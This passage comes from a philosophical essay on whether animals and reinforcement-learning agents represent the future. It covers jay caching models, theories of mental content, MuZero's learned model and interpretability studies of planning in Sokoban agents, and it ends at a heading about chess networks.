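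The same rule could explain why the jays in Correia's experiment came to store a food they had just filled up on. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a bird adds its present hunger for a food to the food's learned attraction. A bird full of peanuts has a hunger of 0.2 for peanuts and 0.8 for kibble, so at first it stores kibble. But whenever it recovers food at the storage tray, it is hungry for peanuts. If the learned attraction rises to 0.9 for peanuts and only 0.1 for kibble, peanuts win by 1.1 to 0.9. The bird now stores a food it has little appetite for, because its hunger during past recoveries made peanuts more attractive at the tray.

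The second rule accounts for an experiment in which researchers moved the worms that jays had stored. The birds could put worms only in tray A, but a day later they found them in tray B. After this happened twice, they preferred to store in B, while birds whose worms had stayed in A still preferred A. In the simulation, finding tray A empty reminds the bird of the worm it put there, so its disappointment can weaken its tendency to repeat the previous day's choice.

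Brea and colleagues also built a rival model, Planning-By-Replay, that formalizes mental time travel. It records the bird's experiences in order, finds past moments that resemble the present one, and plays the record forward a few steps from there. What the bird found in those episodes then affects where it stores food. Across the 28 experiments, this model did no better than the model-free one.

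The comparison doesn't test the two ideas quite fairly. Brea and colleagues adjusted each model's settings separately for each experiment, and none of their models captured the large differences between experiments when the same settings were used for all of them. A researcher who already knows about the breakfast experiment can also choose a rule that links hunger to places. Even so, the simulations show that an agent doesn't have to simulate anything or think about time to provide for a need it doesn't currently feel. Clayton, who in 2007 credited jays with a concept of the future, co-authored this model.

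People who think foresight requires thinking about time can accept all of this. It means that providing for a future need is not enough to show foresight, and that they need a better account of what the simulated jay lacks.

### Updating the present and reasoning about other times

The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack offer such an account in *Thinking in and about time* (2018), which distinguishes two systems for dealing with change. A temporal updating system maintains a single model of how things are now, including things out of sight, and changes it when new information arrives. A temporal reasoning system represents events at different times and the order in which they happen.

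Suppose a man sees milk in his fridge in the morning and later learns that his flatmate has drunk it. If all he could do was update his model of the world, the model would change from milk to no milk and keep no record of the earlier state. If he can also reason about time, he can think that there was milk this morning, that there is none now and that there will be some tomorrow, without contradiction, because each thought is about a different time. Hoerl and McCormack argue that animals have only the updating system, that children start out the same way and gradually learn to reason about time, and that adults use both.

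An animal can be sensitive to time without thinking about it, which makes this claim more plausible than it first sounds. In one experiment that Brea and colleagues simulated, jays stored peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days they looked in the first two trays and found that three-day-old crickets had rotted. On the sixth day they searched the third tray more for peanuts than for crickets, as if they had worked out how old the crickets were.

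The simulated jay has several layers of memory cells, and each night the memory of a stored item moves to the next layer. A cricket stored three days ago therefore activates the fourth layer, and finding rotten crickets weakens the link between that layer and searching. Two such finds are enough to make the bird avoid the third tray. Because the active layer tracks the cricket's age, the bird can decide how to treat a cricket now without thinking about the day it stored it. Hoerl and McCormack could therefore count this jay as an animal that only updates.

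Their critics doubt that clocks alone can explain animals' behaviour. One commentary on their article describes a hummingbird that drains a flower and returns after different intervals, sometimes finding nectar. To learn how long the flower takes to refill, the bird seems to need a record of those intervals, which a clock that shows only the present count doesn't provide. Viera and Margolis (2019), in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time*, point to research on how animals perceive the order of events across different senses, such as whether a flash came before a sound. They conclude that animals represent at least some relations in time. Both objections weaken the claim that animals represent nothing about time, but learning an interval or perceiving the order of two events does not amount to thinking about tomorrow.

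Keven (2019), in *Let's call a memory a memory, but what kind?*, argues that animals have event memories, which differ from episodic memories but can still guide action. Melnikoff and Bargh (2019), in *Problems with the dual-systems approach to temporal cognition*, think a single system that becomes capable of representing time explains human abilities better than two systems do. If they are right, there may be no sharp line between updating and reasoning about time, and an animal or an artificial agent could have part of that ability.

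Another commentary draws on wild orangutans, whose behaviour seems to involve the next day. Large adult males in Sumatra make loud calls that females use to stay within earshot. van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, analysed 1,169 calls by 15 males. They measured the angle between the direction a male faced while calling and the direction he later travelled. If the two were unrelated, the angle should average 90 degrees. For the last call before a male settled in his night nest, the median angle was 49.5 degrees at eight the next morning and 50 degrees at four in the afternoon, although the afternoon figure comes from only 24 days of data.

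van Schaik and colleagues conclude that the males plan their routes well in advance and announce them. The calls do show that something about the direction of travel lasts overnight. However, a male could have a place he is heading for as part of his model of the present, stop when it gets dark and continue when he wakes. A ship's autopilot set to a compass bearing would also be pointing the right way in the morning. Hoerl and McCormack (2019), in *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, defend their position against the animal behaviour that commentators cited. The difficulty for both sides is that an updating system with clocks, maps and lasting goals can explain a great deal, so it is hard to say which behaviour would count against it.

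### Whether a rollout has a before and after

Hoerl and McCormack wrote about people and animals, so applying their distinction to artificial agents is an inference. Parts of these agents fit the updating system very well. When Dreamer plays, for example, each new version of its running memory replaces the last. Reinforcement learning theory favors this design because an ideal state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next, so the agent needs no separate record of when anything happened.

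While MuZero is at the fork, a rollout lets it produce a latent state for C and compare it with one for D, without treating either as its present location. A system with only one constantly revised model of the present couldn't do that. But representing a situation other than the present one doesn't place it in the future. A person can picture a beach without picturing it as part of next summer's holiday or last year's.

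In MuZero's equations, s¹ is the state one step ahead and s² is the state two steps ahead. The dynamics function receives a latent state and an action, but not these step numbers, and it does the same calculation whether the result is one step away or fifty. The numbers could therefore be a convenience for people reading the equations, in which case they would not provide the missing order.

However, the order of steps in the rollout does affect what the agent does. With a low enough discount factor, the agent chooses water one step away over better food two steps away, but it chooses the food if both are one step away. Training also ties the steps to real time, because it compares the reward MuZero predicted for two steps ahead with the reward that arrives two steps later. Predicting the right reward at the wrong step counts as an error. So the sequence tracks the order of events in the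 world, and the agent uses that order to choose its actions.

The agent can still do very little with the sequence. A woman who expects a parcel on Thursday can decide not to go away that day, and on Friday she can conclude that it is late. MuZero builds a new search tree at each move, so when it arrives at A it doesn't match A to the state it predicted one step earlier. It also can't detect during play that a predicted reward is overdue. Its rollout orders events starting from now, but gives no times that the agent can return to, compare or use for another purpose. A general value function that predicts the number of steps left in a run comes slightly closer to thinking about time, because it represents the delay as a quantity that other parts of the agent could use.

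An experimenter could test for more than this, with some care. Suppose a display at the fork shows how many steps remain before a gate in front of C closes, and the agent learns to go left only when it has enough time. It could do this by treating the countdown as one more feature of the present, like the colour of a light. A harder task would teach the agent separately that the food arrives before the gate closes and that the gate closes before the maze floods. The agent would then have to act on a fact it was never taught, that the food arrives before the flood. Success with new events in new orders would be reasonable evidence that the agent can reason about order in time, and the agent wouldn't need to be conscious to pass.

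### Human foresight and foresight in general

The obvious objection to this view is that it defines foresight by how people foresee things. The objection applies most strongly to Tulving's version, because for him mental time travel involves a conscious sense of oneself as existing in the past and future. Davies and Clayton point out that there is no widely accepted sign of consciousness that doesn't involve language. It may therefore be impossible to establish whether any animal has true episodic memory, which is why researchers call what they find in jays "episodic-like". By Tulving's standard, nobody could find out whether a jay or a MuZero agent has foresight, however well it prepared for future events.

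Wearing is also an awkward case for the view. He can't imagine his own future, but he can conduct a choir, which requires him to signal each entry before the singers come in. He is then acting on information about something that hasn't happened yet. It is more natural to say that he has lost one kind of foresight than that he has none.

This is less of a problem for Hoerl and McCormack's version, because it doesn't require anyone to relive or pre-live an experience. The philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues argued in 2014 that people with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time. Someone can know that a birthday comes after Christmas, and that both are still to come, without being able to picture either. The ability to reason about time therefore seems separate from mental time travel, and a machine might have only the first.

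A defender can also say that thinking about time makes a practical difference and isn't just a human peculiarity. The girl with the spoon prepares for one particular party, while the simulated jay prepares for mornings in general, and only after it has gone hungry in the same place several times. If the jay were told that breakfast would be missing only next Tuesday, it couldn't use the information. This limits what such an agent can prepare for, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no foresight about the mornings it has learned to expect.

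## What would make an internal state about the future

A photograph shows a particular cat partly because light from that cat reached the film. The meal the maze agent may eat in two steps can't have caused the agent's present state at the fork, because the meal hasn't happened yet and may never happen. If that state is about the meal, something other than a causal link from the meal must make it so.

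A theory of content explains what makes a state about one thing and not another. Philosophers developed most of these theories for perceptions and beliefs about the present. In the maze, they often give different results for the stored value of 9 and the C that a world model predicts. One way to compare the theories is to ask what would count as a mistake under each, and whether the agent's learning signal would reflect it.

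### Correlation with what comes later

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever triggers it. A small dark dot crossing a frog's visual field makes certain cells fire, so those cells represent the dot, or the fly that produced it. This theory rules out representations of the future.

Theories based on information more easily allow a state to be about the future, because a state can correlate with a later event that didn't cause it. A falling barometer carries information about tomorrow's storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. In the maze, the common cause is the experimenter's practice of putting food at C, which led to the rewards that gave Left its value of 9 and will lead to food being at C on the next run.

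However, the 9 also correlates with the food the agent ate yesterday and with today's maze layout. Correlation also doesn't explain how the 9 could be mistaken. If the food is missing one morning, the correlation was weaker than it seemed, but that alone doesn't make the 9 false.

Dretske allowed for mistakes by adding learning. As Butlin explains in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Dretske required an internal state to correlate with some feature of the environment. The system must also learn to behave in a certain way in that state, partly because of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and pecking in that state brings food, so the state comes to serve as an indicator of pellets. If the bird later pecks at a red bead, it has made a mistake.

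Under these conditions, the internal state of a maze agent with only a policy is about the present. Its state at the fork correlates with being at the fork, and the food only helps explain why the agent learned to turn left there. The value of 9 is a better candidate for a state about the future, because it correlates with future reward. But the programmer built in the rule of choosing the larger number, so the agent never learned it, and on a strict reading the value fails Dretske's test.

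Dretske insisted on learning in order to exclude things like thermostats. He concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske discussed artificial networks that learn. The strict reading seems too demanding here as well. The agent learned the number from what followed the left turn, so a built-in rule for using it shouldn't deprive the number of content.

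### Functions that involve later events

The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a state's content by how the rest of the system uses it. She calls the part that uses the state its consumer. The consumer did its job in certain past cases, and those cases explain why the system works as it does now. The state's content is the condition that had to hold in those cases for the consumer to do its job. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that launches the tongue. Launching it helped the frog's ancestors survive only when food was in front of them, so the state that triggers the launch is about food.

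This theory offers a good answer to the puzzle about causes. On every past run, when the agent was at the fork, the food was still two steps in the future, and turning left succeeded because food came later. Those runs are over, but they favoured a relation between the agent's state and what followed it. When the agent is in that state again, the same relation links it to something that hasn't happened yet. If the food has gone, the condition for success doesn't hold and the state is in error.

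The 9 still represents only an amount of discounted reward, because the learning rule would respond the same way to anything else that earned as much. A bare policy doesn't represent even that. Millikan distinguishes representations of how things are from directives, such as motor commands, that stand for how things should become. A policy's "go left" is a directive, so it can't be a false prediction even when it is bad advice.

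### Whether a value is like fragility

A glass is fragile now, even if it never breaks. Fragility is a present property, although explaining it means mentioning what would happen if someone dropped the glass. A value may similarly describe how promising a situation is now, with later rewards entering only into the definition of "promising".

There are good reasons for this reading. The agent's value of 5.4 for Right is correct even though the agent never turns right and never drinks the water. The case is stronger when rewards depend on chance. Suppose there is food at C on only nine runs out of ten. The correct value of Left is now 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, but each run brings a discounted reward of either 9 or 0. The value 8.1 is therefore correct as a description of the agent's prospects, though it would be wrong as a forecast of the reward on any single run.

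The two readings also differ if a power cut stops the run just as the agent reaches A, when the food is certain and the stored value is 9. The agent got nothing, so a forecast of 9 was wrong, but the left turn may still have been as promising as the agent's estimate implied. The learning rule can't decide between these readings, because the programmer has to choose how it treats interruptions. If the program counts the power cut as the end of the run, the temporal-difference error is:

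0 − 9 = −9

If it counts the power cut as a pause and uses the stored value of A, the error is:

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0

The fragility reading is compatible with values having something to do with the future. Someone who packs a glass carefully because it is fragile is acting on information about what could happen to it. But the reading suggests that the 9 isn't about any particular meal. A predicted C is more plausibly about a particular event, although it is also conditional, since it assumes that the agent turns left.

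The temporal-difference error is only a rough guide to when a value is false. If the food in the maze disappears overnight, the 9 is false from the start of the next run, but the error on the step from S to A is still zero because A's estimate is out of date too. The error is −10 only on the next step, when the agent finds nothing at C. With a step size of 0.5, A's estimate then falls to 5, and the value at the fork doesn't begin to change until the following run.

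A correct value can also produce an error. Suppose the experimenter moves the reward, so that the agent gets 9 on reaching A and nothing at C. The value of Left is still exactly 9, but the first step gives:

9 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 9

With the same step size, the update raises a correct estimate to 13.5. The update compares one estimate with the next, so it corrects mistakes only over many runs. In board games, MuZero instead trains its values by comparing them with the final result of the game.

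### Maps and emulators

A city map represents streets because the lines on it are related to one another in much the way the streets are. The philosophers Nicholas Shea, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski have defended versions of the idea that some internal states represent through this kind of structural similarity. One of Shea's examples is the rat hippocampus, where cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to become active together. A rat can use this pattern to plan a route.

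Almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect, so Shea also requires that the system use the similarity, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require that the degree of similarity help explain the system's success. The maze agent's transition model meets both requirements. If an experimenter edits the table so that A leads to the water and B to the food, the agent will turn right and do worse, because the table no longer matches the maze. The 9 alone has no parts that could match anything. A whole table of values has some structure, but that structure matches only the ranking of the options.

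However, the model, like a map, describes a fixed layout. It provides information about the agent's future only when the agent uses it to work forwards from its present position.

In Rick Grush's theory, an emulator is an internal process that takes a copy of a motor command and predicts the resulting sensory feedback. It can run alongside the body or alone, as when someone imagines reaching for a cup. Grush reserves the word "representation" for states that can stand in for an object when it is absent, and distinguishes these from states that carry information while in contact with their object. MuZero's dynamics function fits this description well, because it can run without anything happening in the game.

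Signals from the arm take time to reach the brain, so an emulator can also estimate where the arm is now instead of predicting where it will be. The same process could produce the same state in both cases, and only how the state was used would determine whether it was about the present or the future.

### The formal environment and the world

Rusanen and colleagues argue that when a robot predicts where a leaf will be in half a second, its forward model represents only possible states of the algorithm's formal environment, which they compare to possible worlds. Even if that environment represents the real one, they argue, the forward model need not, because representation isn't always transitive.

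This is a useful corrective, especially since engineers decide which states a robot's model can distinguish. A model with no variable for wind can't predict a gust. But the argument shows only that representation needn't carry over, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Rusanen and colleagues draw. Someone can use a photocopy of a map to find a street, and the photocopy then represents the street, just as the original map does. If a robot learns from its cameras and adjusts its model whenever a real leaf lands somewhere unexpected, it is hard to see why the model's predictions would concern only the formal environment.

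Rusanen and colleagues accept that success in physical tasks often requires enough correspondence between the two environments, but they add that a robot may achieve it without representing anything, for instance if feedback only recalibrates its movements. Whether a forward model is about the world would then depend on how the particular robot uses it.

They also hold that the success of these representations depends on reward, not accuracy. But suppose the agent's model of the maze predicts a reward of 20 at C, where the food is worth only 10. The agent turns left and gets the best reward available, but its prediction is wrong, and a learning rule that compares predicted and actual rewards would compute an error of 10. Reward may explain why the agent has a model, but we still need accuracy to explain what is wrong with this one.

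### The case against content

Hutto and Myin reject the assumption behind all of these theories. They accept that a creature's internal states vary with its surroundings and that its actions are directed at things, but deny that this gives those states content. Tree rings vary with a tree's age without being true or false about it. Evolution or learning can explain why a frog responds to flies, but on their view it doesn't explain how anything in the frog could be true or false. They explain action by appealing to reactivations and re-enactments of earlier responses. On this account, the maze agent goes left because past meals strengthened its tendency to do so, and saying that the 9 is "about" anything adds nothing to the explanation.

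Rusanen and colleagues reply that this might be enough for a fly, which has a small body and few choices. A person catching a leaf has to combine sight and touch, coordinate several limbs, allow for delays and consider untried actions. This shows that the person needs complex internal machinery, but Hutto and Myin could accept the machinery and still deny that it has content.

The point about untried actions is stronger. Suppose an agent learned one day that S leads to A, and learned on another day, when the experimenter placed it directly at A, that A leads to food. It then turns left at the fork for the first time and gets the food, with no earlier response there to re-enact. To explain the turn, an observer has to mention that the agent's internal states are related to each other as the places in the maze are. The same correspondence explains the agent's mistakes, because the agent goes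 the wrong way if its model has the food at the wrong end. An enactivist can call this correspondence a mechanism, but it fills most of the role that content was supposed to fill. Saying that the 9 merely steers the agent left leaves out much less, so the enactivist objection is more convincing for values than for models.

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position between these two. She thinks cognitive science does need internal representations, but the content essential to its theories is mathematical: a state stands for the input or output of a function that the system computes. Researchers may add that the state also stands for an edge, a fly or next week's food, but she regards this as a gloss that shows how computing the function helps the creature in its usual surroundings. On her view, MuZero's dynamics function takes a vector and an action and returns another vector and a number,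 and "the position after this move" is a gloss on the result.

Egan's account avoids many disputes about whether a state is really about food, reward or a room. But it also makes "about the future" part of the gloss, so that description depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain. The description still isn't arbitrary, because some glosses explain an agent's success far better than others.

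### Models that are right only about value

MuZero is a hard test for these theories because its latent states are trained only to help predict reward, value and policy, up to five steps ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes a latent state as having "no semantics of environment state attached".

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to build models like this. Take any policy and any function v that assigns a number to each state. A model can be used to calculate:

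E[ R + γv(s′) ]

For a given policy and function, the Bellman update is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected discounted value that the function assigns to the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a faulty model of the maze has the left branch ending at D, the place with the water, but still predicts a reward of 10 for getting there. The run ends at C or D, so both have a value of 0. Both the true model and the faulty one therefore give 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 for the step from A. They differ only for a function v that assigns different values to C and D. If v is 1 at C and 0 at D, the true model gives 10.9 and the faulty one gives 10. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only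 a perfect model remains.

A planning agent doesn't need most of those functions, though. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that a model give every policy its correct value. Many different models can meet this condition, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy. Such a model can treat irrelevant features, like the background of an image, arbitrarily. The faulty maze model gives every policy the right value, so an agent could use it to make optimal choices even though the model is wrong about where the agent will end up.

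Grimm and colleagues also argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards this kind of equivalence. Its predicted states then contain more information about the future than a single value does, but less than a prediction of the next room. Three changes to the maze after training show the difference:

| Change | Value of Left at the fork | MuZero's predictions | Prediction of the next room |
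|---|---|---|---|
| The food disappears from C | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The agent gets 9 at A and nothing at C | Right | Wrong about when reward comes | Right |
| The left branch leads to a new room with equally good food | Right | Right | Wrong |

A theory based on function therefore implies that a latent state two steps into a MuZero rollout is about the future, but only about the reward, prospects and best actions at that point. The designers' remark about semantics doesn't rule this out, because it describes what they required of the latent states, and training could give the states a function that nobody specified. Training could also have made the states represent more than it required, so researchers have looked inside trained models.

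### What researchers found in MuZero's model

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained agents on a simple task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, position and speed, fully describe the car. When they plotted the agent's encoding of every situation, they found that MuZero had largely recovered this two-dimensional space without being trained to do so. It had stretched the space so that situations the car could quickly move between were close together. For a theory based on structural similarity, this is good evidence that encodings of the present represent the car's situation.

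De Vries and colleagues plotted one successful MuZero run twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the model predict the later states. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one went through a completely different region of the latent space. So the state MuZero predicts for a later step differs from the state it encodes when it reaches that step.

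The prediction could still be meaningful, because a predicted path could preserve the right relations in a region of its own, just as two maps of the same city can use different scales and colours. de Vries and colleagues tested their agents by showing them the real situation only every so many steps. All of the agents kept solving the task when they saw it once every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. The predicted states must therefore have kept enough information to choose good actions for a while, but this was a single repetition on a very simple task.

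He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model predicts even value accurately. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned. Predictions for short sequences were very accurate. Errors grew as the sequences got longer, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy, and were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the agent's own policy.

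When He and colleagues had the agents search without guidance from the learned policy, using only the model to estimate values, the search failed completely in two of the three tasks. They suggest that the model may mainly give MuZero a richer way of computing values and policies. If so, a "predicted state" might be closer to an intermediate step in a calculation than to a stand-in for a future situation. This is speculation, but it fits the results better than the idea that MuZero has an accurate simulator it can use for any plan. The model's errors don't by themselves count against the claim that it represents the future, since any representation must be capable of being wrong.

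Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, turned predicted states back into images. They used three Atari games and two board games, Go and Gomoku (where five stones in a row wins). In the board games, the images were accurate a few steps ahead but blurred by 20 steps. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball soon became blurred or disappeared. Unlike ordinary MuZero agents, these agents were trained to produce the images, which favored latent states that kept visual detail MuZero doesn't normally need.

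In one Gomoku example, the search continued after Black had already won, and the model predicted states in which White also completed a row of five. No legal game could reach such a position, so these states were inaccurate representations of a future board. But their values still correctly indicated that Black had won, and across many games the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. This is what one would expect if the states' main function is to predict value.

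### Matching predictions to later states

EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, adds a training requirement that comes much closer to making predicted states about future situations. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the model so that each state it predicted, up to five steps ahead, would be close to the state the agent encodes from the real image at that step. This target contains at least a few hundred numbers, whereas a reward is a single number.

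This changes what counts as an error. If the left branch of the maze leads to a new room with equally good food, MuZero's training registers no error, but EfficientZero's does, provided that its encoder distinguishes the new room from the expected one. On a theory based on function, EfficientZero's predicted state has the job of matching a particular later state. That later state is the agent's own encoding of what it will see, so the prediction is also about the room, to the extent that the encoder distinguishes rooms.

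Ye and colleagues tested the difference with a decoder that turned latent states into images. With the matching requirement, the decoder could recover the basic content of future frames from predicted states. Without it, the decoder could reconstruct only the current image. The ordinary model may still have held the information about future frames, but in a format unfamiliar to the decoder. Ye and colleagues describe the decoder as reconstructing an image from its encoded state, and de Vries and colleagues had found that MuZero's predicted states lie in a different region from its encoded ones.

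The matching requirement also made the agents play much better. After two hours of experience on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero's average score was 1.943, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Without the requirement, the average was 0.881. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's theory would predict something like this, because success should fall when a model resembles its target less. But removing the requirement changes everything the network learns, including how it encodes the present. A cleaner test would be to alter only a trained agent's predicted states and see whether its choices change to match.

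## Whether agents act on the future states they encode

A system can contain information about the future without using it. A doctor may be able to tell from a blood sample that a patient will probably develop diabetes, but nothing in the patient acts on that information. To test whether an agent uses its predictions, researchers can alter them and see whether its choices change to match. They have not yet done this with EfficientZero, but they have with other agents.

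A researcher using a probe is in the same position as the doctor. She trains the probe after the agent has been trained, and the probe may combine the agent's activations in a way that no part of the agent does. In a board game, the position and the players' habits largely determine what happens next, so almost any network that encodes the board well will contain a lot of information about future moves. Even if a theory of content implies that some state of the maze agent is about the food, the agent has foresight only if that state helps cause the turn.

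In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Thomas Bush and colleagues list three conditions that an agent must meet to count as planning when it acts:

- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

The maze agent that runs its model at the fork meets all three conditions. An agent with only a value table doesn't form plans, because it stores no sequence of actions. The conditions don't specify how an agent predicts consequences, so an agent without an explicit world model could also meet them. People who think learned prediction is enough for foresight will find the conditions too strict, since an agent can act on a successor representation without forming a plan.

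### Reading future moves from a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues applied these conditions to an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a type that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It is model-free and learns only from reward. Its recurrent network has three layers of memory, each a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network runs three internal steps before each move.

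DRC agents behave like planners. They have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the agents' internal workings.

They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things about each square of the board:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode, and from which direction it will next do so
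- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction the next such push will go

The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could label a square only after the agent finished the episode, because the right answer depends on what the agent does later.

They trained simple linear probes on 3,000 episodes to read these answers from the agent's memory, and tested them on 1,000 more. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always guessed "never" would usually be right. To correct for this, they used a score that gives each answer equal weight. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question, but did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a great deal but the memory probes very little, which suggests that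 the agent stores the answer for each square at that square.

Probes of the network outperform probes of the raw board, so the probes can't be computing the predictions entirely by themselves. However, the raw-board probes saw at most nine squares, and a linear probe can't trace a route around walls from so small a patch. The comparison therefore shows that the network has computed something about where the agent and the boxes are going, but not that it did so by planning.

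### Evidence that the agent forms and evaluates plans

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, with several growing in parallel. In one level, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to.

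Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is qualitative. They chose the examples, and an arrow might disappear for reasons unrelated to any judgment about where the path led. Their case is weakest for the condition that the agent evaluates plans, because almost all their evidence for it is of this kind.

To study how plans form, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra internal steps. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those steps, although nothing on the board had changed. It is not obvious why the predictions would improve if the network had merely stored a fixed reaction to each board.

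The researchers also examined 50 versions of the agent saved during early training. The versions whose future moves were easier to decode also solved more extra puzzles when given time to think. This links the decoded paths to the agent's planning-like behaviour, though both could have improved simply because the agent was getting better at the game.

### Changing the plan to change the route

To find out whether the decoded paths influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. For each answer, such as "never" or "down", a trained probe has a vector w of 32 weights. Adding this vector to the agent's memory g at a square pushes the memory towards that answer:

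g′ = g + w

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. The routes were for the agent in one type of level and for a box in the other. The researchers wrote "never" on the short route and a single direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight rotated or reflected versions of each, for 200 per type. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

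| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent routes, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent routes, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box routes, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box routes, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for agent routes, but the results varied widely between vectors, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in the last layer. Some evidently disturbed the agent enough to make it take a longer route. The trained vectors worked far more reliably.

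This is good evidence that the decoded paths influence what the agent does. The researchers specified only the first direction of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. After the intervention, the probes decoded a new path along the long route, so it seems to have changed the agent's plan and not just its next move.

It is still unclear what the altered activations represented to the agent. Writing "never" on a square might have worked like drawing a wall there, so that the vector meant "this way is blocked" rather than "I won't go this way". Finding another route would still have required planning, but the probe's label would be wrong. The agent's value estimate could help test this. Each step in Sokoban carries a small penalty, so the estimate should fall slightly if the agent now expects a longer route, and much further if the level now seems impossible to solve.

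*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) partially checks these findings. Teams of AI agents received the research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the results or internet access. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the original study's 11 findings. They were better at decoding the Sokoban agent's future moves than at changing them, and they didn't discover that it searches from both ends. The check isn't independent, because Stephen Chung worked on both studies.

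### The circuit that extends and prunes paths

The pictures of growing and disappearing paths would be stronger evidence if researchers knew how the network produced them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this for another DRC agent trained on Sokoban. It finds that the agent's plans can be read without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the paper identifies 59 of them as "path channels". In one such channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

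They tested how much these channels matter by repeatedly erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the gap.

The network builds its paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 5, so the agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version, one set of kernels first marks square 1, because the box is there, and square 4, because it is next to the target. On the next internal step, other kernels extend the path by one square from each end, marking squares 2 and 3 and completing the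 path.

If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative number there. The kernels that extend paths then carry the negative number back along the path to squares 2 and 1. This removes the blocked route so that another can replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one is active. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by cutting the connections between two such channels, after which both routes stayed active.

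These kernels contain part of a transition model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction. Nobody trained the network to predict this. Researchers can locate this information in specific weights, whereas the method of Richens and colleagues can't show where in an agent such information is.

The circuit also strengthens the case that the agent evaluates its plans. The agent drops a route because it predicts that the route leads into a wall. It compares route lengths in a stranger way. The numbers in the path channels don't become smaller for longer paths, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. Shorter routes tend to win because their two ends meet sooner. In the simplified corridor, four pushes take two internal steps to connect, and a detour of ten pushes would take five. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this difference in timing to make the agent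 choose the longer of two paths.

The race normally finds the shortest route because of how long the routes are, much as a person can find the shorter of two strings by pulling both tight. But the agent never works out the length of each route, so someone might deny that the race is an evaluation. It seems fair to say that the agent evaluates whether a route is possible and has a cruder method for finding the shortest.

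Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that probes find a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because a probe gives weight to any channel that correlates with future moves. They chose a different next action for the agent and measured how often changing the activations made the agent take it. For the agent's own movements, this worked 53.2% of the time with the path channels and 20.7% with a probe. For box movements, the rates were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. The results show that a probe can predict an agent's movements well and still be a poor guide to what controls them. They don't contradict the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues obtained, because that test gave the agent a whole level in which to change its route.

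### Look-ahead that a chess network overrides

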